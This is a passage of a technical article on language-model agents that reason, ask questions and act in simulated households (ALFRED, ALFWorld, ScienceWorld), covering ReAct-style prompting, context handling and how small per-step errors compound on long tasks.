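# Language-model agents that reason, ask and act in simulated homes and on robots

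## Language models as agents in simulated households

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues. A language-model agent is a system in which such a model chooses actions. A second program describes a situation to the model in words and carries out the command that the model writes back. Researchers have built such agents to browse the web, write software and direct robots, and household chores have become a standard test for them. Putting a washed cloth in the bathtub, for example, takes several steps in the right order and some knowledge of where people keep cloths, and a computer can check at the end whether the cloth is clean and in the bathtub.

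Some of these agents write out reasoning for their own use between actions, and a few can also ask a person questions. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the alternation of reasoning and action its usual name, and later work added dialogue. Much of the evidence on whether the alternation helps comes from three simulated environments, ALFRED, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

### From predicting text to issuing commands

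The program that connects the model to its environment first sends the model a prompt containing the task, a description of the commands and the first observation (the text, image or sensor reading that the environment returns). The model replies with text. The program finds the command in the reply, runs it, adds the command and the new observation to the prompt, and calls the model again. This repeats until the goal is met, the model issues a stop command, or the attempt reaches a step limit. Researchers call the full record of one attempt a trajectory and use "horizon" for the number of actions a task needs.

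The prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) is typical. It tells the model that it is a home robot with ten skills, such as "open [object]" and "heat [object] with [object]", and instructs it to return only a skill after the word "Action:". The connecting program only has to extract the text after that word and pass it on.

In the notation of Yao and colleagues, oₜ is the observation at step t and aₜ is the action. The model chooses aₜ from the context

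cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

which is everything the agent has observed and done so far. The rule that leads from a context to an action is the agent's policy. A plain language model keeps no memory between calls, so it can use an earlier discovery only if the discovery is still in the context.

One way developers can change what the model writes is to have it reason in writing before it answers, which is known as chain-of-thought reasoning. If asked which of two magazines is older, the model writes down the founding year of each, compares them, and then answers. Nothing outside the model checks those years, so an error in either can make the answer wrong.

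Developers can also put exemplars, which are solved example trajectories, in the prompt. The model continues their pattern on a new task, and its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) don't change.

Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on recorded trajectories, so that it becomes more likely to produce the next output in the record. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the outputs from high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers often use the two methods in sequence. In *Think Fast and Slow*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned two small models on successful trajectories from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for an attempt that finished the task in the required output format and 0 for any other.

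### Looking for things in closed cabinets

All three environments are partially observable, so each observation covers only part of the state of the world. Suppose the task needs a mug that is in a closed kitchen cabinet. The simulator has data on the mug's position, but the agent sees only that the cabinet is closed. It has to open a likely cabinet and try elsewhere if the mug is not inside. It also has to keep track of the places it has already tried, because the current observation does not list them.

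A problem of this kind is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent's actions change a hidden state, and it must choose each action based on its observations so far.

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) produced its expert demonstrations with a planner that can read the hidden state. This makes the task much easier, because the hidden state gives the location of every object and the planner can take the shortest path there. The demonstrations therefore contain no exploration, and a model that only imitates them has no example of what to do after opening the wrong cabinet.

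### ALFRED: chores through a camera

ALFRED runs in AI2-THOR, a 3D simulator of indoor scenes, and uses 120 rooms divided equally among kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. The agent receives first-person images and a goal in everyday English, such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. In the original benchmark, it also receives step-by-step instructions, which crowd workers wrote after watching a video demonstration of the task.

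The agent has 13 commands. Five move it or turn its view, seven act on objects (pick up, put, open, close, switch on, switch off, slice), and one ends the attempt. To act on an object, the agent must also mark the object's pixels in the current image, so a correct plan can still fail if the agent marks the wrong pixels.

There are seven types of task. The simplest is to move an object to a given place. Others require the agent to clean, heat or cool the object first, to move two objects of the same kind, to examine something under a lamp, or to place an object together with a movable base such as a plate.

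The demonstrations average 50 actions. The simulator ends an attempt after 1,000 steps or more than ten failed actions, such as walking into a wall. Some mistakes are permanent. If the task is to put a clean apple in the refrigerator and the agent slices the only apple in the kitchen, it can no longer complete the task.

Shridhar and colleagues score an attempt in two ways. Task success is 1 if every goal condition holds at the end and 0 otherwise, and the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Goal-condition success gives partial credit for the share of conditions met. For example, "Put a hot potato slice on the counter" has four conditions: a potato has been sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on a counter, and the slice on the counter is the hot one. An agent that slices the potato and carries a cold slice to the counter meets two of the four and scores 50%.

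Both measures also have a version that penalises detours by multiplying the score by L\*/max(L\*, L), where L\* is the number of actions in the expert demonstration and L is the number the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the expert gets half the credit. Five people using the same commands through a keyboard and mouse completed 91% of 100 sampled tasks, so the images and instructions contain enough information for a capable agent.

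Current studies often run ALFRED in an easier and smaller form. *AgentSpec* (2026) uses seven tasks, one of each type, with a limit of 200 steps. With each image, the agent also gets a structured list of the visible objects within 1.5 metres, so it has to do much less object recognition itself. Seven tasks give only a rough measure of the success rate, because one extra failure in a single pass lowers it by 14 percentage points.

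### ALFWorld: the same rooms in words

Images make ALFRED slow to run, and they make it hard to tell whether a failed agent misread the picture or chose the wrong action. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the ALFRED scenes as a text world, a simulated environment whose observations and actions are sentences. It omitted slicing and portable containers, leaving six types of task, and dropped the step-by-step instructions, so the agent has only the goal.

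One of the games printed in full takes place in a bathroom. The opening text lists 17 fixtures, including six drawers, two sink basins, a countertop and a bathtub, but no cloth. The goal follows: "Your task is to: put a clean cloth in bathtubbasin." The table gives the rest of the game, with the replies shortened.

| Step | Command | What the environment returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to drawer 5 | The drawer 5 is closed. |
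| 2 | open drawer 5 | Inside: candle 1 |
| 3 | close drawer 5 | The drawer closes. |
| 4 | go to countertop 1 | On it: cloth 2, soapbottle 1, cloth 1, candle 3 |
| 5 | take cloth 1 from countertop 1 | You pick up the cloth 1. |
| 6 | go to sinkbasin 1 | On it: nothing |
| 7 | clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1 | You clean the cloth 1. |
| 8 | go to bathtubbasin 1 | On it: soapbar 1 |
| 9 | put cloth 1 in/on bathtubbasin 1 | You won! |

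The replies describe what is in front of the agent and confirm what it has just done, but the agent has to work out from the goal and the earlier steps whether the cloth still needs washing or the search is over. When a command fails, the reply is always "Nothing happens", so the agent can't tell from it whether it misspelled an object or tried the action in the wrong place.

Four of the text commands ("go to", "clean", "heat" and "cool") each stand for several ALFRED actions, while others, such as "open" and "take", match a single one. "Go to" replaces a walk across the room, and "clean" covers putting the object in the basin and turning on the tap. The nine commands of the bathroom game would therefore take more than nine actions in ALFRED, so step counts in the text game and ALFRED are not directly comparable. The agent can also examine objects, switch on a lamp and list what it is carrying.

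Most of the variation in length comes from searching. The cloth was in the second place the agent tried. In another of the printed games, the agent must bring two remote controls to an armchair. The game lists 21 drawers, and going to each one and opening it would take 42 commands, but one remote control is on a side table and the other is on a sofa. Yao and colleagues report that a game can have more than 50 locations and take even an expert more than 50 steps. Studies also set different limits on length, which affects how their results should be read. Shridhar and colleagues stopped each training game after 50 commands, while Yang and colleagues stop test games after 30. A game that needs 35 commands counts as a failure under the lower limit however well the agent plays.

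The usual measure is the success rate on 134 "unseen" games, set in rooms that do not appear in the 3,553 training games. A further 140 "seen" games reuse the training rooms with the objects rearranged. At a success rate near 70%, a test of 134 games has a standard error of about four percentage points, so small differences between agents are weak evidence that one is better. Rates for single task types are even less precise because they rest on fewer games. Only 17 of the unseen games require two objects, so each one changes the success rate for that type by six points.

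The text version also leaves out some of the physics. For example, an agent can put a large pot into a microwave that would be too small for it in the visual simulator. Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent on text and found that it completed 35% of the unseen games in text, but 10% when it had to work from ALFRED's images and move through its rooms. The agent was a small model by present standards, but no model faces obstacles such as misrecognised objects and collisions in ALFWorld. A success rate there therefore measures planning and search, and is little evidence of how well an agent can see or move.

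### ScienceWorld: school experiments in a house

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is a text world built around the elementary-school science curriculum. It has ten connected locations, including a kitchen, a workshop, a greenhouse and the outdoors. Its 30 types of task cover ten topics and range from boiling a liquid to working out which trait of a plant is dominant. Each type has at least ten variations, which change the substance, the starting room or the furniture. Some variations disable the stove, so the agent must find another way to heat things.

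In one task, an agent must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It finds the fork in the kitchen and issues the command "focus on metal fork", which registers the fork as the object being tested. It then carries the fork to the workshop and wires it into a circuit with a battery and a light bulb. If the bulb is on, the agent puts the fork in a blue box, and otherwise in a green one. Because most language models were trained on text saying that metal conducts, a companion task replaces the fork with an invented substance whose properties the simulator draws at random, so the agent can find the answer only by running the experiment.

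The agent reads a description of its room, including the exits and visible objects. Containers hide their contents until the agent opens them, as in ALFWorld. Unlike in ALFWorld, the world also changes on its own. Heat passes from a stove to a pot and then to the water, and a plant dies if nobody waters it, so the agent sometimes has to wait or come back in time.

The simulator has 25 kinds of command, with slots for objects. Filling the slots with the roughly 200 types of object gives about 200,000 possible commands at each step, nearly all of them useless. The simulator can therefore supply the admissible actions, a list of the commands valid at that moment. Most of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested relied on this list, and the language models they had trained to write commands freely often wrote invalid ones. Agents can also rely on such a list too heavily. When Shridhar and colleagues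 trained ALFWorld agents to choose from a similar list, the agents overfitted to the training games and completed no tasks in the visual simulator. Results from the same environment may therefore reflect quite different levels of difficulty, depending on whether the agent had the list.

Wang and colleagues ended each attempt after 100 steps. An easy mode shortens the tasks by opening all containers in advance and letting the agent jump straight to any room.

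An attempt earns points for the required goals, such as turning the named substance from solid to liquid, and for 2 to 15 optional subgoals along the usual route, such as switching on the stove. The total runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 in many later papers. In the set-up that *Sub-goal Distillation* (2024) describes, the agent receives the score with the observation after every action, a running measure of progress that ALFWorld lacks. Because of the partial credit, an agent can have a high average score and still leave many experiments unfinished. In tests by Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model averaged 72.4 points out of 100 but had a success rate of 54%.

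## How an agent that reasons, asks and acts is built

Every command in the bathroom game is an environment action, which changes or inspects the world. An agent that also reasons and asks writes thoughts and questions, neither of which goes to the simulator. The language model needs no new parts for this, since all its output is text. The developers change only which outputs they allow and what the connecting program does with each.

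### Thoughts and questions as extra actions

Let A be the set of environment actions. An action aₜ from A and the observation that follows it extend the context to

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁).

Yao and colleagues enlarged the set of actions to

Â = A ∪ L,

where L is the space of language, meaning any text the model could write. A text âₜ from L is a thought. The connecting program does not pass it to the environment, so no observation comes back, and the new context is just

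cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ).

A thought can't directly change the environment, for example by opening a fridge, but it can affect which command comes next because it is part of the model's input at every later step while it stays in the context.

In a text world, commands and thoughts are both sentences, so the program needs a way to tell them apart. Yao and colleagues put "think:" in front of each thought in their ALFWorld exemplars. In their logs, the reply "OK." follows each thought but carries no information.

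The larger set is also harder to learn. L has no limit, unlike the set of useful commands in a kitchen, so an agent that started from nothing would have little chance of finding helpful thoughts by trial and error. Yao and colleagues therefore relied on what PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, had already learned from text, and left its parameters unchanged. On a question-answering test, they also tried versions with 8 and 62 billion parameters. Prompting these smaller models to reason and act gave worse results than prompting them to answer directly, only reason or only act. After the researchers fine-tuned them on 3,000 successful trajectories, reasoning and acting together gave the best results.

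Dongre, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ReSpAct*, added the user. They marked out a subset U ⊂ L of texts that the agent addresses to a person, which leaves the rest of L for thoughts. When the agent writes a text uₜ from U, the program delivers it, and the person's reply rₜ joins the observations:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, uₜ, rₜ).

Questions attract most of the interest, but U also includes progress reports, failure notices and suggested alternatives. The model receives a person's reply as text in its context, as it does other observations. The reply is less reliable than those observations because a person may misremember what is in the fridge, while a simulator reports its actual contents.

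Researchers call it interleaving when thoughts and questions come between environment actions instead of all before the first one.

### One task, line by line

The game below is an invented example in the style of ALFWorld. The agent has to cool a tomato and put it in the microwave.

| Line | Kind | Text | Lines the model reads before writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observation | The kitchen has six cabinets, two countertops, a dining table, a fridge, a microwave and a sink. Task: cool a tomato and put it in the microwave. | – |
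| 2 | Thought | I have to find a tomato, cool it in the fridge, then take it to the microwave. Countertops and the fridge are the likeliest places. | 1 |
| 3 | Action | go to countertop 1 | 1–2 |
| 4 | Observation | On it: bread 1, kettle 1 | – |
| 5 | Action | go to fridge 1 | 1–4 |
| 6 | Observation | The fridge is closed. | – |
| 7 | Action | open fridge 1 | 1–6 |
| 8 | Observation | Inside: egg 1, lettuce 2 | – |
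| 9 | Thought | Two likely places had no tomato. Going through six cabinets would take a while, and the user may know. | 1–8 |
| 10 | Question | I can't see a tomato on the first countertop or in the fridge. Do you know where one is? | 1–9 |
| 11 | Observation (user's reply) | There are two on the dining table. Use tomato 2, I want the other one for a salad. | – |
| 12 | Action | go to diningtable 1 | 1–11 |
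| 13 | Observation | On it: plate 1, tomato 1, tomato 2 | – |
| 14 | Action | take tomato 2 from diningtable 1 | 1–13 |
| 15 | Observation | You pick up tomato 2. | – |
| 16 | Thought | This is the right tomato, but it isn't cool yet. Fridge first, microwave after that. | 1–15 |
| 17 | Action | go to fridge 1 | 1–16 |
| 18 | Observation | The fridge is open. Inside: egg 1, lettuce 2 | – |
| 19 | Action | cool tomato 2 with fridge 1 | 1–18 |
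| 20 | Observation | You cool tomato 2. | – |
| 21 | Action | go to microwave 1 | 1–20 |
| 22 | Observation | The microwave is closed. | – |
| 23 | Action | open microwave 1 | 1–22 |
| 24 | Observation | Inside: nothing | – |
| 25 | Action | put tomato 2 in/on microwave 1 | 1–24 |
| 26 | Observation | You put tomato 2 in the microwave. Task complete. | – |

The last column shows how the context grows. The model's input for its first command is the opening description and one thought. By the last command, the input has grown to 24 lines, including the goal in line 1 and the user's preference in line 11.

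The three thoughts do not change the kitchen. In line 2, the agent splits the goal into parts and draws on general knowledge of where people keep tomatoes. In line 9, it reviews a failed search and weighs asking a question against searching six cabinets. In line 16, it notes an unmet condition that the latest observation does not mention, since line 15 confirms only that the agent is holding the tomato.

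The agent could have found the dining table on its own in a few more steps, but searching would not have revealed that the user wanted to keep tomato 1.

### The same task with a fixed plan, or without words

An agent that plans everything first has to choose all its commands using only c₁, before it has opened anything. In the tomato game it would have to guess where the tomato is. If it wrongly guessed countertop 1, the command to take the tomato would return "Nothing happens", and the agent would carry out the rest of the plan without the tomato. A developer can add a rule that calls the model again after a failure, but the agent is then no longer working from a fixed plan.

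An act-only agent writes only environment actions. It still responds to what it finds, because each observation enters the context before the next command. Its record of the tomato game would lack lines 2, 9, 10, 11 and 16. At line 17, no sentence in the context would state that cooling comes next, so the agent would have to work that out again from the goal and its past commands.

Yao and colleagues built their act-only agent by deleting the thoughts from the same exemplars, so that the two prompts would otherwise match. The act-only exemplar they print for a cleaning task still contains one thought, probably by mistake.

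An agent can also reason once at the start and then only act. It then has a written plan to refer to, but its reasoning can't account for anything it discovers later. Interleaving reasoning and acting lets the model revise the plan in words after an observation, as in line 9.

### How often to think

For question answering, where an attempt takes only a few searches, Yao and colleagues put a thought before each action in every exemplar. For ALFWorld, where an attempt can take dozens of commands, thoughts appear only at some points and the model decides where to put them. To make the ALFWorld exemplars, people solved three training games of each type and typed in their thoughts as they went. In these thoughts, they split up the goal, noted which part was complete, picked the next part, or suggested where an object might be. Each prompt contains two of the three trajectories.

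One of the printed exemplars, about washing a lettuce, has five thoughts and eight commands. The agent goes to the fridge, opens it and moves on to the dining table without writing a thought in between, because the plan hasn't changed.

They also wrote a dense version of the same exemplar, modelled on Inner Monologue, a 2022 robot system that puts feedback from the environment into the model's prompt. It has the same eight commands, along with nine thoughts that are mostly repetitions. "First I need to find a lettuce" appears four times. Agents with this prompt did worse than those with sparse thoughts, but the comparison is weak evidence about frequency alone because the dense thoughts also leave out the list of likely places.

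Some current prompts require the model to alternate strictly between thoughts and commands. The ALFWorld prompt used in *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows one output per turn. The model must write a thought after an observation and a command after a thought. This makes the agent predictable and easy to check, but searching 21 closed drawers would then take 42 commands and 42 thoughts, nearly all of which would repeat that the object has not been found.

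The choice also affects how many outputs the model has to produce. In the tomato game it produced 14: ten commands, three thoughts and a question. If thoughts and commands had strictly alternated, the ten commands would have required 20 outputs, even without the question.

In the method that Zhao and colleagues are testing, a thought can also bring notes from earlier attempts into the context. If the model includes a retrieval marker in the thought, the connecting program looks up the notes and adds them before the next command. The world still doesn't change, but the model receives information that it had not written itself.

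### What the prompt contains and how the model replies

The ALFWorld prompt for ReSpAct requires the model to use exactly one of three formats for each reply, "Think:", "Speak:" or "Act:". It then gives eleven command patterns, such as "take {object} from receptacle", for the model to fill in with names. The exemplars show when to speak. In one, the agent has to put two credit cards in a dresser. It asks the user where to look, finds three cards on the countertop, and asks which two to take.

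*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a format without exemplars that is common in training studies. In each reply, the model writes its reasoning between thought tags and then one command between action tags. The prompt also lists the admissible actions for the model to choose from, which makes the task easier, as it does in ScienceWorld.

The two formats also differ in how much of the history the model sees. An agent in the style of Yao and colleagues reads its whole trajectory. AdaStep builds a new prompt at each step, containing the task, the number of steps so far, the current observation, and only the most recent observations and actions. The prompt leaves out earlier thoughts, so if the model works out in step 1 that it must cool the tomato before going to the microwave, it has to work this out again in step 2. It also drops old observations, so in a long search it may no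 longer show that the agent has already tried a cabinet.

The reason is that space in the prompt is limited. In AdaStep's ALFWorld experiments, a prompt can be at most 2,048 tokens long (the word pieces a model reads and writes), and an attempt can run to 50 steps. A full record with a thought at every step could easily exceed the token limit.

### Limits on questions

An agent that can ask questions may ask too many. Dongre and colleagues tried a variant of their prompt with dense thoughts and feedback, and the agent often fell into needless conversation. In one printed failure, the agent has to put a saltshaker on a cabinet, but its command "put saltshaker 1 on cabinet 4" returns "Nothing happens". It then writes three thoughts and three messages to the simulated user (here a language model that answers in place of a person) and never tries another command. The command likely failed because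 the agent wrote "on" where the prompt's grammar requires "in/on", because it had not gone to cabinet 4, or both. The record shows no command to go there, even though the simulated user suggested it and the agent agreed.

A simple safeguard is to cap the number of steps an agent can take and questions it can ask. In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) built a version of ALFWorld in which the request leaves something out, such as the destination, the number of objects or whether to heat or cool them. At each decision the agent issues either a command or a free-text question, and a small language model answers the questions from a private list of facts about the task. Each attempt allows 60 decisions, with at most 50 physical steps and eight questions.

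When questions and steps have separate limits, asking a question doesn't use up steps the agent needs to move around. The agent therefore has no reason to ask fewer questions than the cap allows, unless the scoring penalizes asking. The cap of eight questions prevents endless conversation but doesn't help the agent choose which questions to ask.

### One model or several

In the text worlds, one model writes the thoughts, the questions and the commands. On a robot, the command is usually the name of a skill, such as picking up a sponge, and a separate controller turns it into movements. The formal account stays the same, except that A is now the set of skills.

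Some robot systems also split the choice of action between two models. In SayCan, another system from 2022, a language model proposes actions and a second model re-ranks them according to what the robot can do in the current scene. The second model can rule out a sensible but impossible step, such as picking up a sponge that is out of reach. A language model working alone gets no sign of the problem until the skill fails, and then only if something reports the failure to it in words.

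### Reasoning models and tool calls

The original prompts needed exemplars partly to show the model what a thought was. In *ReAct Prompting*, the page for their code, Yao, Zhao and colleagues now recommend that people with other tasks use an agent from the LangChain software library that works without exemplars. Since then, developers have trained models to reason in writing before they answer and to call tools. A tool is a function that the developer describes to the model by name, purpose and inputs. The model writes a structured request to use the tool, and the developer's program runs the function and returns the result to the model.

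Tool use follows the same loop. The tool call is the environment action, its result is the observation, and the reasoning before the call is the thought. In the weather example from Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, the developer supplies one tool description and a question about Paris, with no solved example. The model writes a thought, requests the weather, receives the temperature, and answers. For the tomato game, a developer could define one tool for each household command and another for asking the user.

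In the same guide's example of interleaving, a user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. Without interleaving, the model reasons once, calls a calculator, queries a database, and answers, with no new thought after either result. With interleaving, it writes a thought when the calculator returns 7,500 and another when the database returns 5,200. Both versions complete the two calls and find that the revenue is 44% above average. Interleaving would matter more if the first result were surprising, because only the interleaved version can reconsider in writing before the second call.

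Anthropic's *Thinking*, the current documentation for its Claude models, describes an arrangement close to the sparse one in ReAct. The model decides when and how deeply to think, and the developer can only push it towards more or less effort. Developers can't switch thinking off in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. These models may still skip thinking on an easy request, but researchers can't use a setting to turn them into strict act-only agents for comparison.

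Several recent Claude models can also write a short progress update before a tool call, for example that they have found the cause of a bug and are about to edit a file. Anthropic distinguishes these updates from reasoning because they are for the person watching. They belong to U in Dongre and colleagues' terms, except that the agent continues without waiting for a reply.

### Whether earlier thoughts stay in the context

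A model that reasons between tool calls can build on its earlier thoughts only if it receives them again. In 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* required developers to send back the thoughts from the model's last message, complete and unmodified, with the tool result. The current rules are more detailed but keep this requirement.

Anthropic treats a series of tool calls and results as one turn, which ends when the model finishes its response. All thoughts within the turn stay in the context. Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, and all Fable and Mythos models also keep the thoughts from every earlier turn by default. With older Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to 4.5, Anthropic's servers remove earlier thoughts when the user sends a new message that isn't a tool result.

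This makes it important whether the developer has the agent ask questions by ending its turn or by calling a tool. Suppose the agent in the tomato game runs on one of the older models and ends its turn to ask where the tomato is. The user's answer starts a new turn, and the thoughts in lines 2 and 9 disappear, while the commands and observations remain. If the agent asks through a tool instead, the answer comes back as a tool result, the turn continues, and the thoughts stay. The newer models keep the thoughts either way.

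Old thoughts that are kept count as input, like the rest of the conversation. In a long session they can fill a large part of the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in. Developers can clear them, though according to Anthropic, keeping them does not make the model perform worse.

Keeping the thoughts also restricts how a developer can write the prompt. On the newest Claude models, each thought is tied to the conversation before it. If the program changes the general instructions, the tool descriptions or an earlier message, the thoughts after that point fail a check and the servers can reject the request. A program that trims the history at every step, as AdaStep does, therefore can't keep the thoughts. The list of admissible actions changes as the agent moves around, so it has to go in the tool results instead of the tool descriptions.

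Researchers also see less of the reasoning than they did in 2022. The thoughts in a ReAct log are plain text, so anyone running the agent can read them, or rewrite one and let the agent continue. Anthropic returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form, which the program must send back unchanged. At most, the developer also gets a readable summary written by a different model. If the agent takes the wrong tomato, the developer can look for the reason in the summary, but it may leave out the sentence that led to the mistake.

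## Why alternating thought and action should help on long tasks

A thought might make the agent's next command more likely to be right, or help the agent notice and fix a mistake. Both effects should matter more on long tasks, which give the agent more chances to fail.

### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and a single error ruins the attempt, then a task of N steps succeeds with probability pᴺ. A 50-step task would succeed about 36% of the time when p is 98%, and about 61% when p is 99%.

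If the agent still errs on 2% of steps but catches and repairs half of its errors before they do any damage, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the success rate rises from 36% to 61%. The table gives the success rate for tasks of other lengths at the same 2% error rate.

| Steps in the task | No errors caught | Half caught | Nine in ten caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 98% |
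| 50 | 36% | 61% | 90% |
| 200 | 2% | 13% | 67% |

Repairs take extra commands, which can also go wrong. The agent makes one error per 50 steps on average. If it catches half of its errors and each repair takes four commands, the average attempt grows by two commands and the success rate drops from 61% to about 59%. The extra commands matter little unless the attempt is close to its step limit.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to show that an agent that gets each step right with probability p can complete a task of about ln s / ln p steps at success rate s. For a success rate of 50%, that is 34 steps at 98% reliability per step, 69 at 99% and 138 at 99.5%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

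In most household tasks, one error need not ruin the attempt. Opening the wrong cabinet wastes a few commands, although slicing the only apple may be irreversible. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) account for both kinds of error with a simple model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. At each step, an attempt that is on course has a 3% chance of going off course, for example because the agent picks up the wrong tomato. An attempt that is off course has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. If the agent never recovers, about 5% of attempts are on course after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step while off course, about 60% are. The researchers chose these probabilities for illustration, but the results show how much can depend on recovery.

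### Whether one error leads to another

The formula pᴺ also assumes that the error rate stays constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fit data from the research organisation METR reasonably well. The data covered AI agents' results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve and found that every model's failure rate fell as a task went on.

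*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that a curve of this kind can't settle the question. Suppose half the tasks have a failure rate of 1% per minute and the other half 10%. Nearly all successes on long tasks then come from the easier half, so the average curve flattens as if the failure rate were falling, although it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task give more information. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate and some evidence of a rising one for leading models. In the newer data, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. The apparent rise could also appear only because the time a person takes is a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI.

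Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then showed them one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they compared had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

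To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even when all of these were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost little accuracy from length alone but still did worse after a history of errors.

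Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because their reasoning did not refer back to old answers, or because the program removed the reasoning from earlier turns. An agent that rereads its old thoughts may not be protected in the same way. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not remove the problem, and telling models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results.

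Later work suggests the problem extends beyond running totals. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. Neither outside feedback nor a successful self-check removed the effect.

The error rate can also rise for one part of a task and stay flat for another. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small model number 400 records, without reasoning, and flag any it had seen before. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, but its error rate in spotting repeats was about six times as high in the second half. When Serval changed one number in the model's history, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs.

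*Beyond pass@1* (2026) also reports that reliability falls faster than independent errors would predict, and attributes this to positive correlation between errors. But correlation alone would make reliability fall more slowly. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed in 81% of attempts when errors are independent, but in 90% when errors always occur together. Reliability falls faster than independence predicts only if the error rate per step rises as the task gets longer, as in the running-total experiment.

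These experiments use artificial tasks, and the evidence from household tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from ALFWorld and judged that about 48% resembled self-conditioning, but an agent may also repeat a mistake just because the game is hard. If errors do lead to more errors, catching one early helps more than the table suggests.

### What thoughts could contribute

Yao and colleagues list several uses of thoughts, each of which depends on a premise that could be false.

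**Subgoals.** Splitting "put a clean cloth in the bathtub" into finding, washing and placing helps if the model handles short pieces more reliably than the whole task and then follows the plan it wrote. *LEAD* (2026) supports the first premise, since isolating the steps of long puzzles from one another improved reliability more than shortening the context did. The second premise is doubtful. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote a plan and then played ALFWorld in the ReAct style. Only 22–27% of trajectories completed the planned steps in order, and almost none did when the plan had eight or more steps. Some departures may have been sensible, such as when a cabinet turned out to be empty. However, programs that enforced a type of plan raised success from 48% to 92%. The best type in ALFWorld tried several plans and kept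 the most promising attempt, which would rarely be possible in a real kitchen. If written subgoals help by guiding the agent, giving it the same subgoals in the wrong order should make it do worse.

**A record of progress.** The full history already shows whether the agent has washed the cloth, so a note helps only if the model can't reliably work this out from the history. In Serval's experiment, an exact reminder before each record corrected the wrong number within two steps in all 20 runs. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a survival game, similarly suggests that explicit progress counters help agents keep their place in long loops, but that agents may forget final steps that have no counter. If notes help for this reason, their benefit should grow with the length of the task, and accurate notes written by a program should work about as well as the model's own.

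A thought can use common knowledge to name the likeliest places for an object. If a mug is equally likely to be in any of ten closed cabinets, the agent opens 5.5 on average before finding it. If a thought correctly narrows the search to three, the agent opens two on average, which saves seven commands at two commands per cabinet. But an act-only agent has the same model and may go to the right cabinets without naming them. Thoughts therefore help in this way only if writing them leads the model to use knowledge it would not otherwise use. Putting objects in random places would test this, since the advantage should disappear when common knowledge no longer predicts where things are.

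Alternating thought and action lets an agent repair its plan after a surprise, provided that it notices the problem and the world still allows a repair. *ASIWorld* found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after much trial and error, but did worse when no error message prompted them. As *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out, revising a decision in the context does not reverse its effects on the environment. For example, an agent cannot restore an apple it has already sliced. If repair is a main benefit, moving a needed mug halfway through a game should hurt an agent that reasons only at the start much more than one that reasons throughout.

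A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing intermediate results lets it do more computation before it commits to a command. This helps only if the command is too hard to work out at once. In the running-total task, large models without written reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3, could not reliably add more than six numbers in one reply, while DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons first, could add more than 100.

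*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) separates the benefit of extra computation from that of keeping notes. Its agents moved files while a background program locked and unlocked them, and had to work out from the history which were locked. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke a lock. With reasoning, the rate was at most 2.3%, even when each thought was deleted before the next turn. Keeping the thoughts made little difference over eight turns, so extra computation explains most of the benefit there. Over sixteen turns, keeping them cut violations from 4.6% to 1.7%.

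Many household commands need much less inference. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an agent that has just opened the bathroom door only needs to go through it. If thoughts help by adding computation, removing them from such steps should cause almost no extra errors, while removing them where the agent must combine several observations should cause many more.

### How observations could correct the reasoning

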